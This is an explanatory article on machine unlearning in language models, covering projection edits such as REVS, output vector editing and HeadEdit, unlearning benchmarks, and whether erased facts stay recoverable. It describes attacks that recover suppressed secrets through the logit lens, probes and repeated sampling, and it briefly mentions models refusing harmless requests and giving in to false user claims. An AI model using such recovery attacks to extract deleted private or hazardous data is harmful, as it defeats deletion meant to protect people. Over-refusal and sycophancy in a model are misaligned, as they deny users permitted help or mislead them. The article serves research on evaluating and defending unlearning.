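# Whether low-rank projection methods remove knowledge from language models or leave it recoverable

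## What it means to remove knowledge from a language model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to delete something specific from a trained model without training a new one. The target might be one person's email address, or what the model has learned about making viruses more dangerous. Retraining a large language model for every deletion request would cost too much, so researchers edit the trained model instead. One family of methods uses linear algebra to find a few directions, among the thousands of dimensions in the model's internal vectors, that seem to carry a fact or concept. These methods then project those directions out of the vectors, or change the weights that produce output along them. The edits are fast, and their immediate effect is easy to calculate. It is much harder to establish whether the knowledge is gone, partly because "gone" can mean several things.

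Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, trace the demand for unlearning to Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, which lets people require companies to delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read the article as also covering models trained on that data, though this reading is still in dispute. Copyright concerns followed, as authors sued AI companies over their books, and then safety concerns about models that could help someone build a weapon. These concerns call for different degrees of thoroughness. A publisher may be satisfied once the model stops reproducing pages of a novel, but someone worried about pathogens has to consider users who deliberately try to recover the deleted material.

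### One prompt through a transformer

Suppose a model learned during training that Orla Venn, an invented novelist, comes from Bergen. If a user types "Orla Venn's home town is", the model should continue with "Bergen".

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an embedding for each, a long list of numbers. In the largest version of GPT-2, an older model that researchers still study, each embedding has 1,600 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. A "hidden state" is the value of this vector at a given point in the stack.

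Attention, one of the two parts of a layer, moves information between positions. The model makes its prediction from the vector at the last token, "is", which initially contains no information about Venn. An attention head takes a weighted sum of information from earlier positions, multiplies it by the head's output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "is".

The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately, and most of the edits in this field aim at it. Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, a method for deleting memorised email addresses and similar strings, write it as

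MLP(x) = FF₂ σ(FF₁ x).

The matrix FF₁ turns the incoming vector x into a list of scores, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that damps the low ones. Call the resulting list of activations a. The matrix FF₂, the down-projection, then converts a into something the layer can add to the stream. Written out by columns, that last step is a sum:

h = FF₂ a = a₁n₁ + a₂n₂ + a₃n₃ + …

Each column nⱼ is a fixed vector, and the activation aⱼ sets how much of it the layer adds, so one can think of the columns as a store. Suppose one column points towards "Bergen" and its activation is high only when the input concerns Orla Venn. Then a row of FF₁ detects the subject, the matching column of FF₂ supplies the answer, and the fact is stored in that pair. Much of the support for this view came from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting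 Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They broke MLP outputs into the contributions of single columns and found that many columns promote words with a recognisable common theme. They also used the columns to steer GPT-2, cutting its toxic output by almost half. Real facts, however, tend to be spread over many columns and several layers, and one column usually contributes to many facts.

The unembedding matrix U comes after the last layer and has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The model rescales the final hidden state and multiplies it by U to get one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The logit for "Bergen" is the dot product of the rescaled hidden state with the "Bergen" row of U, so it is large when the two point in similar directions.

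Because all layers add to the same running vector, a researcher can also multiply that vector by U after a middle layer and see which tokens score highest. This method is called the logit lens. In GPT-2, the first layers mostly give nonsense, the middle layers often give a fair guess, and the later ones refine it. For Venn, "Norway" might lead for a few layers before "Bergen" overtakes it. With GPT-Neo-2.7B, another small open model, the lens can show little that makes sense before layer 21, although the earlier layers are clearly doing something. If "Bergen" does not show up in the lens, the hidden state may still hold it in a form that U does not translate.

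### The linear algebra, on a sheet of paper

A hidden state h with only two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a flat sheet. A direction is an arrow v of length one, and the dot product vᵀh measures how far h extends along v. People say that a direction "carries" a concept when this number tracks the concept.

Orthogonal projection drops an arrow's shadow onto a line, at a right angle. Erasing a direction means keeping what the shadow leaves out:

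h − (vᵀh)v = (I − vvᵀ)h,

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. If h = (3, 1) and v = (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The arrows (3, 1) and (3, −1) now land on the same point, and no later calculation on that point alone can tell which one it came from.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can span. In two dimensions, a rank-two matrix may stretch or turn the plane, but its outputs still cover the whole plane, while a rank-one matrix flattens the plane onto a line. A low-rank edit adds a matrix of small rank to an existing matrix, which may be very large. For example, replacing a down-projection matrix W with (I − vvᵀ)W stops it from writing along the unit vector v. The two matrices differ by vvᵀW, which has rank one. In the largest GPT-2, W has about ten million entries. The edit may slightly change most of them, but it leaves the part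 of W's output perpendicular to v unchanged.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) describes how a matrix stretches space. In two dimensions, a matrix turns a circle into an ellipse, which may be completely flat. The SVD lists the ellipse's axes from longest to shortest, along with the perpendicular directions on the original circle that map to them. The singular value for each direction is how strongly the matrix stretches it. The pseudoinverse reverses the stretching and returns zero for any direction the matrix flattened. Some methods need a pseudoinverse of U to get from edited logits back to a hidden vector. A truncated pseudoinverse uses only the k largest singular values.

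### Three different claims

Someone who has edited a model to remove knowledge of Venn's home town might claim that the model no longer outputs it, that the hidden states no longer reveal it, or that the weights no longer contain it. A small numerical example is enough to show that these claims differ.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "Bergen" and "Turin". The final hidden state for Venn is (3, 1). The first number encodes that a town comes next, and the second encodes which town, with 1 for Bergen and −1 for Turin. The "Bergen" row of U is (1, 2) and the "Turin" row is (1, −2), so the logits are 5 and 1, and softmax gives "Bergen" a probability of 98%.

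Deleting the second entry from both rows of U makes both logits 3 and both probabilities 50%, so the model will do no better than chance on any prompt that produces this hidden state. The first claim holds. But the hidden state is still (3, 1), and a probe (a small model trained to read information out of hidden states) can name the town correctly every time from the sign of the second number alone. The second claim is false, and so is the third, since nothing before U has changed.

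Another option is to restore U and delete the second number from the hidden state while the model runs, so that (3, 1) becomes (3, 0). The output is again a 50/50 guess, and this time a probe at that point finds nothing either. But the MLP column that supplied the 1 is still in the model file, so removing the deletion step brings "Bergen" back. Zeroing the column might remove the knowledge, but a second copy might remain in another layer.

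The first of these situations occurs in real models. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove a general version of it. If moving the hidden state along some direction adds the same amount to every logit, softmax cancels the change, so information along that direction cannot reach the output, however much of it the hidden state holds. The proof makes convenient assumptions about noise, but the mechanism does not depend on them. They also tested a Llama-2-7B that had gone through negative preference optimisation, a fine-tuning method that lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten. When they asked it in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, it answered 2004, but a probe on its layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005. One question chosen as an illustration is little evidence of how often this happens, but it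 does show that one of the two claims can be true without the other in a working system.

Suppression usually means that the model stops producing the knowledge, though it may still hold it. Removal means that nobody can recover the knowledge from the hidden states or the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale, from "behavioral suppression" through "representation-level attenuation" to "true forgetting", which requires the model to behave like one trained from scratch without the data. The survey mostly covers gradient-based training, and none of the methods it includes meets that requirement.

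Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose reserving the word "unlearning" for this classical retraining standard. A model retrained without Venn's biography meets the standard, but it may still guess Bergen if the remaining data mentions that she writes in Norwegian and sets every book in a rainy harbour city on the west coast. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, therefore split the goal in two. They use "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples, even if the model can still guess the information, and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept, including examples that nobody listed. Venn's privacy claim arguably calls for untraining. A recipe for a pathogen calls for unlearning, because it is equally harmful whether the model memorised a step or worked it out.

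A model retrained without the erased fact is a useful baseline for testing whether the edited model's weights still contain it. Recovering the fact from the edited model shows that its weights contained the fact only if the same attack does worse on the retrained model. Otherwise the attack may have supplied the answer itself. This risk is greatest for fine-tuning attacks, so the better ones train on some of the erased facts and test on others.

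The claim an editor needs to defend depends on who might attack the model. A user of a closed model can only send prompts and read replies. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes unlearning hazardous knowledge with closed models in mind. The company edits the model just before serving it, and can edit it again if a customer's fine-tuning brings the material back. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer fix the copies people have downloaded. Anyone with the file can attach probes to each layer, compare the matrices with those of an earlier release, or fine-tune the model for a few hours. Shankar and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that only the top rung of their ladder gives any protection against such a user.

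### Forget sets, retain sets and what the benchmarks score

In practice, an editor works with two datasets. The forget set contains the content to remove, and the retain set represents everything the model should keep doing as before. Choosing the forget set takes judgment. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital.

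*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), one of the three dominant benchmarks, avoids having to choose which real facts to remove by using invented ones. GPT-4 made up 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, while checking that it still knows the other invented authors, real authors and general facts. The main score, the truth ratio, divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right one. A statistical test then compares the edited model's ratios with those of a model that never saw the forgotten authors. This comparison is the benchmark's main strength, and Yoon and colleagues criticize several later papers for leaving it out and checking only whether the right answer has stopped appearing. One weakness of the benchmark is that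 the invented facts are added in a short fine-tuning run at the end of training, so they may be easier to remove than facts from the original training. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) nonetheless calls *TOFU* the "de facto testbed" for language models.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real text, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books as forget sets. For the books, the retain set is a fan wiki about the same stories, so an edit has to be quite precise to pass. The edited model should not continue a passage word for word or answer questions about it, and an outsider should not be able to tell that the model ever trained on the text. An edit can fail this last test by being too strong, because an abnormally low probability for a famous book suggests that it was removed. The other criteria are general usefulness and how well the method handles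 large deletions and successive deletions. Most of the eight methods tested reduced memorisation to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage about what had been in the training data.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would help spread it. Researchers usually pair WMDP with MMLU, a broad exam on academic subjects, to check what else the edit damaged. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which uses a projection method, still follows this set-up. It takes the domain papers supplied with WMDP as its forget set and Wikipedia text as its retain set, and reports accuracy on both exams.

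Each WMDP question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. Li and colleagues took whichever of the letters A to D had the highest logit as the model's answer. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, began at 65.5% on biosecurity. After Contrastive Unlearn Tuning, the forerunner of their better-known method RMU, it scored 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. On a test of 1,000 questions, a guesser's score typically varies by about 1.4 points, so 29.3% would be slightly better than guessing. A score far below 25% would suggest that some knowledge remains, because a model can only avoid the right answer reliably if it has some information about which answer is right. Even a score of exactly 25% measures only how often the model picks the right letter. A model that picks A every time gets roughly that score, and so does the toy model with the edited U when it has four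 towns to choose from instead of two.

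## Editing neurons through the inverse of the output projection

If one column of a layer's down-projection pushes the residual stream towards "Bergen" whenever the input concerns Orla Venn, the simplest remedy is to set that column to zero. Researchers usually call such a column, together with its activation, a neuron. But a neuron normally contributes to other outputs too. Ashuach and colleagues tried zeroing neurons to remove email addresses that GPT-J-6B, an older open model, had memorised. Zeroing five neurons made the target addresses fairly hard to extract, but the model then failed to reproduce any of the addresses it was supposed to keep. Zeroing only one neuron did less damage but hid almost none of the target addresses.

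REVS (Rank Editing in the Vocabulary Space) keeps the neuron but changes its output. It computes which tokens the neuron promotes, lowers the score of one of them, and converts the altered scores back into a neuron. The last step requires inverting the unembedding matrix U. U has no exact inverse, so REVS uses an approximate one, which explains much of how these edits behave.

### REVS step by step

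Suppose the secret is the address lewis.david@email.com, which the model produces after "Contact David Lewis at". The tokenizer splits it into "le", "wis", ".d", "avid", "@email" and ".com". An outsider needs the whole address, so REVS hides only the two rarest tokens, here "wis" and "avid". It uses a high token ID as a rough sign of rarity.

For each target token, REVS multiplies each layer's MLP output by U and looks up the target's rank, where rank 1 is the token with the highest logit. If the target already ranks far down the list, REVS leaves the layer alone. Otherwise it shortlists the neurons with the highest activations on the prompt (1,000 of them in Llama-3-8B) and edits them one at a time, starting with those that promote the target most. It moves on to the next layer when the target has dropped to about rank 750 in the layer's output, or when it has edited the maximum number of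 neurons per layer, which is 45 for email addresses. Choosing neurons by both activation and association with the target worked better than using either alone. On GPT-J's email addresses, REVS had an overall score of 75.2 with both, 68.8 with activation alone and 22.4 with token association alone.

Editing a single neuron n is a loop:

1. Compute the neuron's logits, v = Un.
2. Replace the target's logit in v with a low value, at first −10.
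3. Map the altered list back with the pseudoinverse, n ← U⁺v.
4. Compute Un again and check the target's rank. If the rank is not low enough, multiply the low value by 1.3 and repeat. If it is too low, multiply by 0.8.

In Llama-3-8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the loop ends when the target token's rank is within 5,000 of 105,000. The code also applies the model's final normalisation before the output projection and undoes it after the inverse projection, but the algebra below omits these steps.

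### Why one pass is not enough

Ashuach and colleagues attribute the need for a loop to approximation errors in the pseudoinverse. A more exact explanation helps predict which tokens will be hard to edit.

The output projection U has V rows, one per token, and d columns, one per dimension of the hidden state. In Llama-3-8B, V is 128,256 and d is 4,096. If the columns are independent, the pseudoinverse is U⁺ = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ, so U⁺Un = n for any neuron n. Projecting an unaltered neuron to logits and back therefore returns the same neuron, apart from rounding. But a neuron has only 4,096 numbers, so most lists of 128,256 logits do not correspond to any neuron. If the editor changes one logit by δ and leaves the others as they were, the new list almost certainly has no matching neuron. The pseudoinverse then returns the neuron whose logits are closest to the new list, measured by total squared error.

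Write eₜ for the list with a 1 at token t and zeros elsewhere, and uₜ for row t of U, stood upright as a column. Then the edited neuron is

n′ = U⁺(Un + δeₜ) = n + δ(UᵀU)⁻¹uₜ.

Taking the dot product with uₜ gives the change that the target's logit actually undergoes:

uₜᵀ(n′ − n) = δcₜ, where cₜ = uₜᵀ(UᵀU)⁻¹uₜ.

The number cₜ is the fraction of the requested change that the edit achieves, and it equals the t-th diagonal entry of the matrix H = U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ, which projects any list of logits onto the lists that some neuron can produce. Because H is an orthogonal projection, cₜ equals the squared length of Heₜ. Projection never lengthens a vector and eₜ has length one, so cₜ lies between 0 and 1. The diagonal entries of a projection add up to the dimension of the space it projects onto, which here is d, so the average of cₜ over the vocabulary is d/V, or about 0.03 for Llama-3-8B.

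Suppose a neuron gives the target a logit of 2 and REVS sets it to −10, a requested change of −12. At the average cₜ, the logit falls by less than 0.4, to about 1.6. If the requested change grows by 30% on each pass, the logit drops below zero on the fourth pass, but the target still has to rank below about four-fifths of the vocabulary. The loop also has to aim for a rank, which depends on every other token's logit, and those logits change too.

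The edit moves the other tokens' logits quite a lot in total. The squared length of the whole logit change is δ²cₜ, and the target contributes δ²cₜ², a fraction cₜ of the total. At the average cₜ for Llama-3-8B, about 97% of the squared change falls on tokens the edit was not meant to affect. There are so many of these tokens that a typical one moves only about a sixty-fifth as far as the target, but the spillover is uneven. The logit of token w moves by δu_wᵀ(UᵀU)⁻¹uₜ, which can be large when w's row of U closely resembles the target's.

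A case with three tokens and two dimensions shows the problem at its worst. Let the rows of U be (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), and let n = (1, 1), so the logits are 3, 1 and 1. The editor wants the second logit to be −3, which makes δ = −4. Here UᵀU is diagonal with entries 9 and 2, so

n′ = (1, 1) − 4 · (0, ½) = (1, −1),

and the new logits are 3, −1 and −1. The second logit has moved half as far as requested, because c₂ = ½. The third has fallen by the same amount. No edit to n could have separated the two tokens, since their rows are identical. Repeating the request takes both logits to −2, then to −2.5, and so on towards −3.

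### Keeping only the largest singular values

REVS uses the full pseudoinverse, although truncating it is a common alternative in numerical work.

The SVD writes U as a sum of d simple pieces,

U = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + … + σ_d p_d q_dᵀ,

with the singular values σᵢ in descending order. The vectors qᵢ are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states, called right singular directions, and each pᵢ is the pattern of logits that qᵢ produces. Since U multiplies by σᵢ along each direction, the pseudoinverse divides by it:

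U⁺ = (1/σ₁)q₁p₁ᵀ + (1/σ₂)q₂p₂ᵀ + … + (1/σ_d)q_d p_dᵀ.

The trouble comes from dividing by very small numbers. If σᵢ is 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the logits along pᵢ becomes an error of 10 in the neuron, and ordinary rounding is enough to introduce errors. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) re-implemented REVS in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*. With the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a round trip through the pseudoinverse on Llama-2-7B had a relative error of up to 0.4%, four times what the original code tolerates. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic cut the error to 0.02%. In a check on 100 memorised passages, 20 were still recoverable at either precision, so numerical error was not what limited REVS there. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weight Tying*, use the full pseudoinverse of the unembedding to give each token a position among the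 hidden states. They say that recomputing it by SVD takes a lot of compute and can be numerically brittle, so they designed their training method to avoid doing so.

Truncation keeps the k largest singular values and drops the remaining terms from the sum. Call the result U_k⁺. Multiplying it by U cancels the singular values and leaves

U_k⁺U = q₁q₁ᵀ + q₂q₂ᵀ + … + q_k q_kᵀ,

which is the projection onto the top k right singular directions. With the full inverse, this product is the identity, so it makes no difference whether the editor rebuilds the neuron from the altered logits or converts only the change in the logits and adds it to the old neuron. Once the inverse is truncated, the results differ:

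- adding the difference gives n′ = n + δU_k⁺eₜ;
- rebuilding gives n′ = (U_k⁺U)n + δU_k⁺eₜ.

Adding the difference to n preserves its component outside the k directions. Rebuilding n deletes that component, whether or not it is related to the target, even when δ = 0. The REVS loop rebuilds each neuron it edits, which is safe with the full pseudoinverse, but using a truncated one for stability would damage every edited neuron.

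In the three-token example, U has a singular value of 3 along (1, 0) and about 1.4 along (0, 1). With k = 1, the truncated inverse turns logits (a, b, c) into (a/3, 0). It maps the intended change in logits, (0, −4, 0), to (0, 0), so adding the result leaves the neuron unchanged. Rebuilding the neuron from the edited logits (3, −3, 1) gives (1, 0), with logits 3, 0 and 0. Rebuilding from the original logits gives the same neuron, so the second logit's drop from 1 to 0 is due to the truncation and is not a partial success of the edit.

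Even the safer form gets weaker as k shrinks. On average it delivers a fraction k/V of a requested change, so keeping 1,000 of Llama-3-8B's directions would reduce the average from about 0.03 to 0.008. There is also no particular reason to expect the top directions to be the ones that matter for a given secret. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, computed the SVD of the unembedding matrices of three open models and listed the tokens that score highest on each leading pattern. For the first pattern in GPT-OSS-120B, these are mostly punctuation and words like "and" and "the". For the first pattern in Gemma-2-2B, they are English spelled with the long s of old printed books, and for several leading patterns in Qwen2.5-1.5B, they are Korean characters. These patterns reflect broad properties of text, and telling "wis" apart from other rare fragments may well depend on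 much smaller singular values. Miyashita examined only the leading 30 patterns, so the paper provides no evidence about the smaller ones.

Discarding most of a vector can be useful, however, when the goal is to read a model rather than edit it. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) trained tiny transformers on chains of logical implications to study what their attention heads extract from the residual stream. Each head does this with query, key and value matrices. These were 128 × 128 and typically had full rank, so an exact inverse would have recovered the entire stream, including the irrelevant parts. Maltoni and Ferrara therefore kept only the largest singular values, about 50 of the 128 for queries and values and about 110 for keys. When they mapped the vectors back and applied the logit lens, the expected token ranked first nearly every time. They had to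 tune the cut-offs by hand, on models with a vocabulary of 28 symbols. Their technique inverts attention matrices rather than U and erases nothing, so its success provides little evidence about whether truncation would help an edit.

### How well REVS hides a secret

To test REVS on secrets that models had already memorised, Ashuach and colleagues searched 15,000 sentences from the Pile, a large public training corpus, with software that detects personal information, then checked which items each model could complete exactly. Llama-3-8B had memorised 205 email addresses and 203 long web addresses, but none of the 357 phone numbers. GPT-J-6B had memorised 288 email addresses. To test REVS on numbers, the researchers therefore had to fine-tune the models to memorise invented ones. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote 200 template sentences like those in medical or tax records, and the researchers filled them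 with made-up US social security numbers. Each number appears in five sentences. The edit uses one of them, and the other four test whether it carries over to new prompts.

REVS was compared with six other methods, all adapted to target the same tokens. Three are editing methods: MEMIT, which normally computes weight changes that insert new facts, and Head-Projection and Max-Entropy, two earlier defences against extraction attacks. The other three train the model by gradient descent: RMU; a version of negative preference optimisation; and FT-L, which fine-tunes the down-projections while limiting how far the weights can move.

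The scoring is fairly lenient. A target token's score is its rank in the model's final output, capped at 100, so any token outside the top 100 gets the maximum score. Efficacy is the higher of the two target tokens' scores, because an outsider needs both tokens. Specificity is the percentage of other memorised secrets that the model still reproduces exactly. The unlearning score is the harmonic mean of efficacy and specificity and, for social security numbers, the score on new prompts. The harmonic mean lowers the score of a method that does well on one measure by sacrificing another.

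| Llama-3-8B | Unlearning score, REVS | Efficacy | Specificity | Unlearning score, FT-L (runner-up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | 89.6 | 98.9 | 82.2 | 37.0 |
| Email addresses | 62.4 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 50.3 |
| Web addresses | 44.3 | 78.2 | 30.9 | 28.0 |

REVS scores highest on all three kinds of secret, but its best result is on the planted secrets, which the models had learned in a brief fine-tuning run. On web addresses, it destroyed more than two-thirds of the memorised strings it was meant to keep. The researchers reused the settings they had tuned on email addresses, so this result may be closer to how REVS would perform on a new kind of secret. Scores on email and web addresses also fell as the number of targets grew.

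Efficacy is an average score, not the percentage of email addresses that are safe. Since the score cannot exceed 100, an average of 59.7 means that both target tokens remained in the top 100 for at least 40% of the addresses. Someone who knew or could guess the other tokens in one of those addresses would have at most 10,000 combinations to try.

REVS left general abilities mostly intact. Scores on MMLU hardly changed, and the largest drop was on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where accuracy fell from 47.8% to 44.2% after the edit to social security numbers. Ashuach and colleagues suspect that hiding digits interfered with arithmetic. REVS's lead over other methods was much smaller on GPT-J-6B, where it scored 81.5 against 78.1 for MEMIT on social security numbers and 80.7 against 78.8 for Head-Projection on email addresses. Part of its large lead on Llama-3-8B may reflect how badly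 the other methods transferred to that model.

The researchers also tried to recover the secrets with three attacks that use the model's internals. The logit-lens attack applies the logit lens after every layer and collects the 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked tokens. The Delta attack collects the tokens whose logits change most from one layer to the next. The perturbation attack inserts random characters into the prompt and then proceeds like the logit-lens attack. An attack succeeds if it recovers the secret at any layer. On Llama-3-8B, REVS's combined resistance scores were 99.3 for social security numbers, 72.0 for email addresses and 82.8 for web addresses. REVS scored highest on social security numbers and web addresses, while Max-Entropy scored slightly higher on email addresses, with 72.8.

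The combined scores somewhat overstate how well the methods work. Llama-3-8B already scores between 91 and 97 against the Delta attack before any editing, so the attack hardly works even when nothing has been hidden. Including the Delta score in the average raises every method's result. The logit-lens scores are more informative. On Llama-3-8B, they match REVS's efficacy on all three kinds of secret, so looking inside the model gave the attacker no advantage over reading its final output. On GPT-J's email addresses, the score dropped from 97.2 at the output to 81.1 under the logit lens, so the intermediate layers did reveal some information there.

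All three attacks read the hidden states through U, and REVS also uses U to decide when a token is hidden. If an edit left the secret in a form that U does not map to the secret's tokens, neither REVS nor the attacks would detect it. Ashuach and colleagues leave tests with probes, and attacks aimed at particular MLP and attention modules, to future work. Their results therefore support a claim of suppression and a limited claim about what can be read from the hidden states through U.

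### A retest, and a similar edit that chooses its tokens differently

Hakimi and colleagues developed output vector editing, a close relative of REVS, and also ran REVS itself on four more models. They wanted to stop a model from continuing a passage of training text when given its opening. Output vector editing solves the same least-squares problem as the full pseudoinverse, so the formula for cₜ applies unchanged. It differs from REVS mainly in how it selects neurons, how large a change it targets, and where in the passage it intervenes.

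REVS repeats its edit until the target token's rank is low enough, whereas output vector editing makes one large edit. If a neuron supports the target token, the edit is set to replace that support with opposition 20 times as strong. Only a fraction cₜ of the intended change takes effect, so the neuron's support is multiplied by 1 − 21cₜ. The support becomes opposition only if cₜ exceeds 1/21, or about 0.048. In OLMo-7B, the open model used most in the experiments, cₜ averages about 0.08 over the vocabulary, so the edit would produce opposition for a token with average cₜ. In Llama-3-8B, a token with average cₜ would keep about a third of its support.

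The results on OLMo-7B fit this arithmetic. In all 28 cases where the median cₜ across the edits was below 0.05, the passage remained recoverable. Where the median was at least 0.20, 43% of passages were recoverable. The two groups of passages also differ in other ways, so cₜ may not explain the whole gap, but a simple property of U seems to partly predict whether an edit will work.

REVS chooses the rarest tokens, which tend to have a low cₜ. In OLMo-7B, the rank correlation between rarity and cₜ was −0.84. Hakimi and colleagues found that editing at the rarest token in a passage, with at most five neuron updates, left 81% of passages recoverable, compared with 50% when they edited at the position where the formula predicted the most suppression for the size of the edit. Ashuach and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results with the rarest tokens. Both findings can be right, because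 REVS can keep pushing until the token's rank falls, so a low cₜ means more passes and a bigger change to the neuron. Rare tokens also appear in fewer other sentences, so editing at them does less damage elsewhere. Editing at the rarest token broke under 1% of the model's correct predictions of the same tokens in other contexts, compared with 11% for the positions chosen using the formula.

The full version of the method, OVE-MA, edits at several positions and recalculates after each edit. To check whether a passage was gone, Hakimi and colleagues generated 21 continuations from the original opening. One came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Five came from beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once, and 15 from random sampling. They counted a passage as recovered if any of the 21 came close to the original text.

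After editing with REVS, OLMo-7B still reproduced only 12.6% of 634 previously reproduced passages under greedy decoding, but 32.0% across all 21 continuations. On a smaller set of 100 passages, raising the number of attempts from 21 to 76 increased recovery after REVS from 28% to 42%. OVE-MA used about five updates per passage, compared with 376 for REVS, and left 14.5% of passages recoverable under greedy decoding and 24.5% across the 21 continuations. Allowing OVE-MA 20 updates per passage cut recovery to 2.1%, but it then broke 53% of the model's correct predictions of the same tokens elsewhere, compared with 4% for REVS.

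In one case, a variant of output vector editing raised the score of the end-of-text token instead of lowering the target token's score. Greedy decoding stopped immediately, but beam search returned 20 tokens of *Paradise Lost* without a mistake.

REVS did better on the other three models. It left 36% of passages recoverable on OLMo-1B, 14% on SmolLM-360M and 14% on Llama-2-7B, compared with 84%, 65% and 18% for the stronger version of OVE-MA. But on Llama-2-7B, hiding a single passage with REVS lowered the model's score on a question-answering test by an average of 8.8 percentage points and more than doubled its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Some of this damage came from poor settings, since the target ranks exceeded the size of Llama-2's 32,000-token vocabulary. After the ranks were rescaled, the score still fell by 7.2 points. On Llama-3-8B, by contrast,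 MMLU scores were nearly unchanged.

Hakimi and colleagues' retest of REVS differed from the original evaluation. They had REVS hide one token near the start of each passage instead of the two rarest, and they did not tune it systematically for each model. They were also promoting a competing method, though they report many results that favour REVS, including its stability over many edits. After 100 successive edits to OLMo-7B, REVS had raised perplexity from 16.6 to about 18.7, with 26% of the passages still recoverable. OVE-MA with five updates per passage left only 3.7% recoverable, but final perplexity ranged from 18 to 124 depending on the order of the edits. Hakimi and colleagues claim only to suppress particular continuations, and explicitly decline to claim that the information is gone.

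### Editing only at the output

Both of these methods change the weights. *HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the weights alone and changes the input to U while the model runs. The aim is to correct unwanted behaviors such as refusing harmless requests, calling tools unnecessarily, or giving in when a user insists on something false.

HeadEdit starts from pairs of completions to the same prompt, one good and one bad. It records the model's final hidden states on each, subtracts one from the other, and centres the differences by subtracting their mean. An SVD of these differences gives a few directions along which they vary most, and the method puts the first r of them into the columns of a matrix B. When the model next generates text, HeadEdit changes the final hidden state h at selected positions, so that the logits become

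U(I − αBBᵀ)h.

With α = 1, this is ordinary projection. A smaller α only weakens the part of h along the chosen directions, and an α above 1 reverses it. The result is the same as temporarily adding a matrix of rank at most r to U. The calculation runs only from hidden state to logits, so it needs no inverse and avoids the shortfall that cₜ describes.

In Qwen3-4B, HeadEdit reduced tool use in cases where no tool was needed from 97.8% to 52.9%, and raised overall accuracy on whether to use a tool from 57.0% to 66.1%. Accuracy improved in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks. He and colleagues did not try to erase knowledge. In fact, HeadEdit relies on the final hidden state containing information that the logits don't reflect. They found that a simple linear probe could often predict the model's behavior from that state before the model generated anything. If this kind of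 edit were used for erasure, anyone with the model file could skip it, as they could any deletion step that runs outside the weights.

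## Projecting concept directions out of activations and weights

REVS and output vector editing start from a token and lower its score, but many concepts don't correspond to a single token. For example, a model's hidden states may reflect whether a biography describes a woman or whether a word is a noun, but no single row of U represents either concept. To erase such a concept, researchers collect labelled examples, look for directions in the hidden states that separate the labels, and project those directions out.

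The simplest way to find a direction is to average the hidden states for each label and take the difference between the two means, δ = μ₁ − μ₀. Another is to train a linear classifier, which scores a hidden state as wᵀh + b, and use its weight vector w. A third, which HeadEdit uses, is to take an SVD of the differences between matched pairs of hidden states, which can give several directions when one is not enough.

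### Editing the stream, its writers or its readers

To project out the direction of a unit vector v, an editor can replace the activations h with h − vvᵀh while the model runs or, as described earlier, replace the weights W with (I − vvᵀ)W. This weight change is a write-side edit because it removes the v component from W's output. A read-side edit replaces W with W(I − qqᵀ), so the part of the input along the unit vector q doesn't affect W's output.

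A write-side edit covers only what one matrix adds. At any depth, the residual stream is a sum, h = e + w₁ + w₂ + …, where e is the embedding and each wᵢ is a vector that some attention head or MLP has added. Projection is linear, so

(I − vvᵀ)h = (I − vvᵀ)e + (I − vvᵀ)w₁ + (I − vvᵀ)w₂ + …

The residual stream is the sum of the embedding and every layer's output, and editing one matrix removes the direction v from only one of those terms. If the embedding contributes 0.5 along v, an attention head 1 and an MLP 2, then editing the MLP's down-projection still leaves a component of 1.5. To keep v out of the stream completely, the editor has to change every attention output matrix, every down-projection, any bias vectors those layers add, and the embeddings, including position embeddings in models such as GPT-2 that add them at the start. The model then computes exactly what it would with the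 activation edit applied after the embedding and after every later addition to the stream. Applying the activation edit at only one layer is weaker, because later layers can add a component along v again.

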